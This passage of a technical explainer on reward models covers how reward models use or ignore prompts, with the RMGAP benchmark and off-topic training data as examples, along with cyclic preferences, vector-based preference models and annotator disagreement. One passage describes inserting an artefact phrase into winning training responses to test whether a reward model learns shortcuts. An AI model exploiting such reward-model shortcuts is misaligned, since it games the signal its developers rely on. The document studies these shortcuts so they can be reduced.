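| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same Mistral model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, 100 examples of each kind | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, as the design requires. With it, even ordinary reward models did much better, so they were using the context. They did worse with scenarios, where the model has to work out which qualities the situation calls for. The retrained model's scores probably overstate its ability, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote its training and test examples in the same way. Pitis and colleagues also made the examples deliberately clear, and so easier to judge.

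A harder test used real votes from Chatbot Arena. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to each prompt that asked for bad examples and told the judge to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed the instruction would agree with the original votes much less than half the time. UltraRM still agreed with 71.9% of them, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. The Mistral model agreed with 64.8%, its retrained version with 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo with 39.3%. This check can be run on any reward model without new responses or annotators. However, the instruction is very unlike ordinary prompts, and a model that fails to follow it may still use ordinary prompts normally.

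Adding a helpful context to 1,000 Arena votes made much less difference. GPT-4 inferred a context from each prompt and its two responses, which raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 77.6% to 79.3% and the retrained version's from 77.2% to 78.1%. The retrained version reached 90.9% only when GPT-4's input included the vote, which leaks the answer. In terms of the bound, the retrained model was good at judging within a context, but GPT-4 could not reliably infer the voter's context.

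A user's past choices may help when no written profile is available. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test examples as each user would. The retrained model predicted 52.8% of the labels without a profile, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real people are less consistent than a language model that follows a written profile, so inferring their profiles would probably take more choices.

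### RMGAP: four responses and four prompts

*RMGAP*, the 2026 benchmark mentioned earlier, extends the reversal check to four responses. It has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each instance, language models wrote four responses to the same request that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote four prompts, each meant to favour a different response. For a request to define armed robbery, one prompt comes from someone drafting legal documents and favours a terse, formal definition, while another comes from someone preparing a workshop for teenagers and favours a long, conversational explanation. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

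A context-free score gives the four responses the same order under all four prompts. Each prompt's favoured response meets the other three, which makes 12 comparisons. Every pair of responses occurs twice, with a different correct answer each time, so a context-free score gets exactly 6 of the 12 right, or 50%. It also picks the same response as the best under all four prompts, and is right once, or 25% of the time. (These figures assume that no two responses have equal scores.)

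| Model | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free score | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, reward model | 62.68% | 39.26% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, implicit score from DPO | 55.38% | 31.07% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.01% | 25.15% |

The best accuracies among the 24 models tested were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on choosing from four, achieved by different models. A model would get 70% on pairs if it applied the prompt perfectly in 40% of comparisons and ignored it in the rest. The implicit score was only about five points better than a context-free score on pairs, which is another reason to test an implicit score before relying on it.

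RM-Mistral-7B's results almost exactly match those of a context-free score, but its scores do depend on the prompt. *RMGAP* also measured how often a model ranked the four responses identically under all three phrasings of a prompt. A context-free score would do so every time, but none of the 24 models did so in more than 61% of cases. RM-Mistral-7B's scores therefore changed with the wording of the prompt without following the preference the prompt expressed. High consistency is not evidence that a model uses the prompt well, since a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

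Some models scored well below 50% on pairs, with the lowest at 30%. These were language models that rated each response with a whole number from 1 to 10. The benchmark counts equal ratings as errors, which probably explains most of the shortfall.

Two language models did most of the quality control, with a third to settle disagreements, and people inspected only a random 20% of the instances. *RMGAP* gives no human accuracy on the task, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown. If people often disagreed about which response suits a prompt, the best models, at about 70%, could be closer to that maximum than they look. The benchmark also tests only whether a model can match style to the prompt, so a model could fail it and still reliably reject answers to the wrong question.

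A developer can build a smaller version from their own data by taking 200 held-out pairs and writing a new prompt for each pair that should reverse the vote. Several people should then judge every pair under both prompts, to confirm the reversals and measure human accuracy. If the model is right about 70% of the time, the standard error is roughly two percentage points.

### Training on off-topic responses

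Liu and colleagues changed the training data so that ignoring the prompt became costly. For each prompt, they borrowed the winning and losing responses from two other examples, which gives four off-topic responses. They labelled the new comparisons by two rules:

- An on-topic response beats an off-topic one, even if the on-topic response lost its original comparison.
- Two off-topic responses tie.

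Each prompt has two on-topic and four off-topic responses, which gives eight comparisons between an on-topic and an off-topic response and six between two off-topic responses. To limit the data, they scored a random half of these comparisons with an ordinary model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

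The ties limit how much a context-free score can gain from style. Before filtering, every original pair appears once with its own prompt, where one response wins, and twice with other prompts, where the two tie. A context-free score must give the winning response the same probability of being preferred all three times. By the calculation used earlier for soft labels, the best probability is the average of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, or 67%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.69. A score that uses the prompt can predict nearly 100% for the original comparison and 50% for the others.

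On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. But the model that Liu and colleagues trained read both responses together and gave the probability that one was better, so it was not a Bradley-Terry model. Lu and colleagues later applied the same method to a Bradley-Terry reward model, and for ties they penalized the squared difference between the two scores. Both teams started from the language model Gemma-2-9b-it, and Lu and colleagues trained on 70,000 of the original comparisons.

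| RewardBench category | Liu, ordinary | Liu, off-topic data added | Lu, ordinary | Lu, off-topic data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 68.0% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% | 82.9% | 91.4% |
| Average of the four | 80.6% | 84.2% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

Only the difficult chat score improved clearly in both experiments. The safety score rose in one and fell in the other, and the reasoning score did the opposite. Lu and colleagues found no improvement in the average score with a smaller, 2-billion-parameter language model. The method may affect safety because refusals are usually generic. When "I can't help with that" appears as a borrowed response, the rules label it a loser or a tie, even when the prompt is harmful and refusing would be right.

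Other results from Liu and colleagues show more directly that the method reduces reliance on artefacts. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses in the training data, then had each model choose the best of several new responses. The model trained with off-topic data was less likely to pick responses that began with this phrase. When choosing from 64 responses without the phrase, it also picked shorter ones, averaging 1,770 characters instead of 2,992. Leaving out the ties made little difference to language models trained with the reward model, so most of the benefit probably came from the off-topic losers.

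### Later repairs

Off-topic responses are easy to reject, so they may not teach a model to tell which of two relevant answers suits the prompt better. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call such augmentation coarse and add finer comparisons. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. The training data also include pairs of answers placed under an unrelated question and labelled as ties. The method raised average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4%, with the largest gain in safety.

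Mao and colleagues leave the data unchanged but change the order in which the model trains on it. At each step they update the model on pairs with a small prompt-free difference and postpone the rest.

Lu and colleagues lower a response's score when their network can't reconstruct the prompt from it. This gave an average of 85.4% on the four RewardBench categories, one point more than their version of the off-topic method. In pairs of long rewrites of the same response, where one drifted slightly off topic, the ordinary reward model scored the on-topic rewrite higher 50.0% of the time, and the new model did so 64.2% of the time. Refusals are also a problem for this method, because a good refusal does not do what the prompt asks. Lu and colleagues therefore switched the adjustment off for the most extreme 7% or so of training pairs, but safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. An answer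 that is on topic but false can also benefit from the adjustment.

### When style is a real preference

Most people prefer correct spelling and clear paragraphs whatever they asked, so an accurate model of their votes needs a part that doesn't depend on the prompt. All these repairs, however, treat a preference that ignores the prompt as a mistake. The tie rule, for example, labels a clear and a garbled response as equal whenever both are off topic. Liu and colleagues assigned these labels by rule, without asking anyone to vote on such pairs.

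Length is harder to classify. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train reward models to discard information about length, format or flattery. They acknowledge that people usually prefer more detailed answers, which are also longer, so discarding length can discard real quality too, as with style control. A prompt can also ask for a particular length. In the armed robbery example in *RMGAP*, the lawyer wants two sentences and the workshop leader wants several paragraphs, so a model that is indifferent to length would fail both.

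How much to correct the scores depends on what they are for. Scores used to predict votes should keep any preference that voters really have, including one for long answers. There is more reason to remove the length preference if the scores will be used to train a language model, because training can exaggerate a mild preference into very long responses.

Comparing accuracy on reversals and log loss on held-out human votes before and after a repair helps to show what the repair removed. If accuracy rises and log loss stays the same or falls, the model has probably replaced a shortcut with use of the prompt. If log loss rises, the repair has also removed something that affects how people vote. RewardBench accuracy can't distinguish these cases because the benchmark doesn't record how voters divide.

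## Recognising preferences that no score function fits

A Bradley-Terry model conditioned on the prompt still assumes that each response to a prompt has one score, regardless of the response it is compared with, and that this score is the same for every voter. The model has to account for the other response if the first assumption fails, and for the voter if the second fails.

### When the rival changes what people look at

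In a 2017 study, people saw maps of two US legislative districts and chose the more compact one. District A beat B in 100% of votes and B beat C in 67%, but A beat C in only 70%. No set of scores fits these rates. A's score lead over C would have to equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so A would beat C nearly every time.

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, explain such patterns by attention. If two items differ sharply in a few features, people judge by those and ignore the rest. In their model,

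log-odds that i beats j = Σ w(k) · ( u(i, k) − u(j, k) ), summed over the salient features k.

Here u(i, k) is item i's value on feature k, and w(k) is that feature's weight. The salient features are the t features on which the two items differ most. If t equals the total number of features, the model is an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model.

A smaller t can produce a cycle. Suppose three responses to one prompt have these values, every weight is 1, and people notice only the largest difference.

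| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A leads B by 2 in accuracy, and they differ by 1 in each of the other features, so A wins on accuracy with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. B beats C on brevity and C beats A on warmth at the same rate. A model that adds up all the features gives each response 3 points, so it predicts 50% for every pair.

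Bower and Balzano fitted the model to 5,150 votes on 94 pairs of districts and compared its rankings with those people had made of larger sets. The model agreed with people's rankings better than the linear Bradley-Terry model did in six of seven tests, with a rank correlation of 0.48 against 0.20 in one of them. However, a small neural network that gave each district a single score beat the linear model in all seven, so the linear model did worse partly because its score was a linear function of a district's features.

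The evidence is less favourable for predicting votes. The salient-feature model and the linear model differed by at most two percentage points on comparisons of shoes (which looks sportier, for example), and the salient-feature model was ahead in only one of eight tests. The salient-feature model also requires a list of measured features on comparable scales, which is harder to draw up for long texts than for maps.

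### The exact condition for a score to exist

Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of the data in which the prompt is x and response y beats y′. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a score function can match the preferences exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that people compare. The left-hand side is the odds that y beats y′, so h is the strength from the ratio form of the model and ln h is the score.

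For three responses, we can check whether scores exist by multiplying the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If scores exist, every h cancels and the product is 1. Win rates of 73%, 73% and 12% pass, since their product of odds is 1 up to rounding. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time, the product is 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 ≈ 2.33, so no scores fit, although these preferences contain no cycle. Fitting then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, as described earlier.

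If each prompt has only one pair of responses, there is no loop to check, so a suitable h always exists. Arena's votes and most reward-modelling datasets are of this kind. An analyst can't use them to show that a prompt's preferences break the condition without assuming that similar prompts have similar preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to how the data arise. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response comes independently from another, p₋. Then P(x, y, y′) is proportional to p₊(y) · p₋(y′), and the ratio above factorises with h = p₊/p₋. The score is

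r(x, y) = ln( p₊(y given x) / p₋(y given x) ).

A response that is three times as common among winners as among losers scores ln 3, or 1.10.

Conversely, if scores r exist, one can choose any p₋ that gives every response some probability, and make p₊ proportional to p₋ · e^r. Independent draws from these two distributions imply the same preferences, but the real data need not have arisen that way.

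A developer can make the condition hold by taking all the "winners" from a strong language model and all the "losers" from a weak one. The fitted score then measures how typical a response is of the strong model, which may differ from what people prefer.

### Looking for cycles in votes

In the district data, many people judged the same pairs on the same question, which allows a direct count of the triples that no single score fits. There were 48 triples of districts in which A beat B and B beat C more than half the time. A single score implies that A's win rate over C is at least the higher of those two rates, and 17 triples broke this rule. Three of these also broke a looser rule, that A's win rate over C is at least the lower of the two. None was a cycle, in which C beats A more than half the time. With about 55 votes per pair, a rate of 70% has a standard error of six percentage points,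 so some of the 17 may be noise.

Results for shapes may not hold for texts, and other tests concern AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) examined whether language models' preferences are transitive when they judge long answers to questions. *ELSPR* (2025) links cycles in AI judges' preferences to responses that are nearly equal in quality or that each have a different stylistic advantage.

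Noise alone can make votes look cyclic. If three responses are equally good and one vote decides each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so 25% of triples look cyclic. Even with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the share is 13%. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that when scores are evenly spaced, chance cycles come almost entirely from close neighbours. The number of these cycles grows only in proportion to the number of items, while the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of items. Cycles among responses with clearly different win rates are therefore better evidence of real cyclic preferences.

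More votes per pair remove most chance cycles, but not those among exactly equal responses, where each majority is still a coin toss.

The direction of the cycles gives a sharper test. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the votes "A over B, B over C, C over A" are exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, because the ratio of their probabilities is the product of the odds of the three votes, which must equal 1. If people instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the first cycle occurs in 34% of triples and the reverse in 3%.

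An analyst can run the test by asking a few dozen people to judge all three pairs, using half of the people to find the more common direction, and counting both directions among the rest. The expected counts are equal even if each person has different scores, as long as each person's votes are independent. The three comparisons should be well separated, since people who remember their earlier choices may avoid contradicting them.

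### Giving each response a vector

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, which first appeared in 2024, propose the General Preference Model. It replaces the score with a vector that a language model computes from the prompt and response. In two dimensions, if one response has the vector (a, b) and the other has (c, d), then

log-odds that the first wins = ad − bc.

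This product is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the responses changes only its sign, so the two win probabilities add up to one. If the second entry of every vector is 1, the formula becomes a − c, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a and c as the scores.

The product also equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the sine of the angle from the first to the second. For example, suppose three responses have vectors of length 1, with A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240. The angles from A to B, B to C and C back to A are all 120 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so each response beats the next 70% of the time, forming a cycle. The full model uses vectors made of several such pairs of numbers and multiplies each pair's contribution by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 2 in this example would raise the win rates to 85%.

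Zhang and colleagues tested the method on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They used a different quality to decide each of the three comparisons in a cycle. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, and a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63%. The paper compares the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing, but no score function could exceed 67%, because a ranking of three responses can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The test shows that the new model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show whether people's votes contain them.

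The advantage on standard benchmarks shrank with larger models and on a newer test. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2 and added a hybrid model, whose log-odds are an ordinary score difference plus the antisymmetric product. The table gives average accuracy for the best version of each model.

| Benchmark | Language model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
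|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 billion parameters | 74.85% | 82.29% | – |
| RewardBench | 8 billion | 90.56% | 91.90% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | 2 billion | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2 | 8 billion | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains, because RewardBench has one pair per prompt and most of RewardBench 2 involves picking the one correct response out of four, which a score function can always put first. The vectors may be easier to train. The hybrid's lead is also small compared with the effect of minor design choices. For example, removing the requirement that vectors have length 1 raised one 8-billion-parameter hybrid from 70.67% to 71.25%.

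The hybrid does fix a limitation of using vectors alone, which cannot always represent a fourth response that beats A, B and C. In two dimensions, the vectors of A, B and C would all have to lie within 180 degrees on one side of the fourth response's vector, but the three vectors of a cycle surround the origin. Huang, Li and colleagues prove that with more dimensions a response can beat every member of some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle whose members cannot all lose to the same response. In the hybrid, a high enough ordinary score always puts the fourth response first.

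### Reading both responses together

A language model that receives the prompt and both responses can represent any preference, including cycles and shifts of attention, but its prediction may depend on which response comes first. Shuffling the order in training is the usual precaution, and it reduces this effect without removing it. Averaging the log-odds from both orders, with the sign of one reversed, makes the two predictions consistent.

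A model that reads pairs also needs more computation. To compare 16 responses with one another, it runs 120 times, or 240 if it reads each pair in both orders, while a reward model or a General Preference Model runs 16 times.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares two 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek models. The one that takes both responses as input at once averaged 69.0% over four benchmarks, and the Bradley-Terry reward model averaged 68.6%. On PPE-P, which consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena, the Bradley-Terry model scored 68.3% and the other model 65.8%. The Bradley-Terry model's score on PPE-P was the highest of all the models listed, including GPT-4o.

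### Annotators who want different things

Suppose half of voters prefer a brief answer and half a detailed one, and each voter picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. The pooled votes split evenly, so a model with one set of scores for all voters gives both answers the same score. Its log loss is 0.693, the same as a coin toss. A model that takes each voter's type as an input can score the preferred answer 2.20 higher, which gives a log loss of 0.325 and an accuracy of 90%.

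Like averaging over prompts, pooling votes from people who disagree can create a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of such a cycle when at least three people rank the responses at random, and the bound approaches one as the number of responses grows. A cycle in pooled votes may therefore call for a model that gives each type of voter an ordinary score function.

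Single votes can't distinguish a divided population from one in which everybody is indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise votes cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more responses. A ranking links several choices by one person, and so do several votes under the same user ID. In the divided population, a person's votes on two similar pairs favour the same kind of answer 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everybody is indifferent. Datasets should therefore keep an anonymous ID for each voter.

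### Inferring a voter's type from a few votes

When nothing else is known about a new user, Bayes' rule can be used to infer the user's type from their earlier choices. In the example above, one vote for a brief answer raises the probability that the user prefers brevity from 50% to 90%, and the model then predicts another such vote with probability 82%. A second vote for brevity raises these probabilities to 99% and 89%.

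*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to make this inference without a fixed list of types. One part of the network turns each of a user's earlier comparisons into a vector, averages the vectors and summarises the result. Another part scores a new response given that summary. The network learns to predict some of a user's votes from others. On simulated users of two types, accuracy was 75% with no earlier votes, 88% with three and 97% with ten. These users always chose the option they preferred, so the network would probably need more votes from real people to be as accurate.

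Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study a tutoring service that starts with no data. The service shows each student answers in two of six teaching styles, learns a mixture of user types from completed sessions, and updates its guess about the current student after every vote. They measured how far the displayed answers fell short of the student's favourite, excluding the shortfall caused by having to show two different answers. Over sessions of 24 questions, the method reduced this shortfall by 44% to 48% compared with choosing styles at random.

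A language model played the students. As a check, two of the researchers read the student profiles and judged 204 comparisons as they thought those students would. They agreed on only 69.6%, so a written description leaves out much of what even a human reader would need to predict a person's preferences.

### Careless voters and dissenting ones

Voters also differ in care. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a reliability q between 0 and 1. The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and flips a coin otherwise, so

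P(i beats j) = q · logistic( s(i) − s(j) ) + (1 − q)/2.

If q is 0.6 and the favourite's Bradley-Terry probability of winning is 95%, the model predicts that it wins 77% of the time. A vote against the favourite has only a 13% chance of being an informed judgement, so it has little effect on the fit. Under the plain model, such a surprising vote would have the strongest effect.

The benefit depends on the raters. In a study of image compression, Aczel and colleagues resampled the raters many times and checked how often each model put the right method first. With raters who had not passed screening, the share of resamples with the right method first rose from 24% under a comparable Bradley-Terry model to 61%. With screened raters, it rose from 98.9% to 99.9%. The correlation with the full reference ranking barely changed in either case. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells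 this kind of evaluation and paid for the study.

In a model that estimates each voter's reliability, q, dissent can look like carelessness. If 70% of people like detail and 30% like brevity, a careful voter who prefers brevity often disagrees with the fitted scores and receives a low q. Showing people some comparisons twice separates the two cases, because dissenters repeat their choices more consistently than careless voters do.

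In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations express no settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets used to train language models, the majority's judgement of harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Some reversals would occur by chance with fewer annotators per prompt, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so averaging over more people would not cancel it.

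### Returning a distribution of scores

A model can also identify divisive responses without data on who likes them. In the mean-and-variance version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, a network gives each response a normal distribution of scores. As in Thurstone's account, a score is drawn at random for each response, and the response with the higher score is preferred.

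When two responses have the same mean score, votes between them split evenly whatever their variances, so the variances have to be estimated from comparisons with responses that have a different mean. Suppose a plain answer and a divisive one both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Against a poor answer with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the plain answer wins 92% of the time and the divisive one 74%.

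*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a distribution over whole-number ratings, which can have two peaks, one from people who love a response and one from people who hate it.

Rating distributions can produce cycles. Suppose response A is equally likely to receive a 2, 4 or 9, B a 1, 6 or 8, and C a 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Normal distributions can't produce cycles, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

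A wide distribution can be a sign that an average hides disagreement, but a developer needs information about a particular user to identify which answer that user would prefer.

### The case for keeping one score

A Bradley-Terry reward model takes little compute, because it runs once per response and returns one number. It is also stable to fit, at least in the linear case, where the loss has a single minimum. The alternatives require estimating more, and there are often too few votes to do so, since most prompts have only one pair of responses and many voters appear only a few times.

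The score is also a convenient training target, because a language model can learn to produce responses with higher scores. But when preferences form a cycle, no response is best. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, any fixed choice loses to one of the others. Only an equal random mixture of the three breaks even against all of them. Both Zhang and colleagues and Huang, Li and colleagues use methods that look for such mixtures.

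In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, language models trained with the more flexible General Preference Model were not clearly better than those trained with Bradley-Terry. With 2-billion-parameter preference models and the same training method, the General Preference Model led to a higher win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (45.6%, compared with 42.1% for Bradley-Terry). But the responses were also 17% longer, and after a correction for length the win rate was lower than Bradley-Terry's (36.1%, compared with 40.0%). An AI judge decided these comparisons.

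Some developers prefer to repair the data. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles as inconsistent labels, and corrects or down-weights those that conflict with a reward model checked against human judgements. Its combination of human and AI labelling reached 84% agreement on subjective cases, compared with 76% for human labelling alone. Treating cycles as errors is sensible if most of them are noise, but it removes the evidence for any that are real.

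Even when a model can represent cycles, its output may be reduced to one number per response. To train a language model, Zhang and colleagues average each response's log-odds of being preferred to the other responses sampled for the same prompt. In the cycle of three vectors, that average is zero for A, B and C, so they count as equally good in training, as they would with Bradley-Terry scores.
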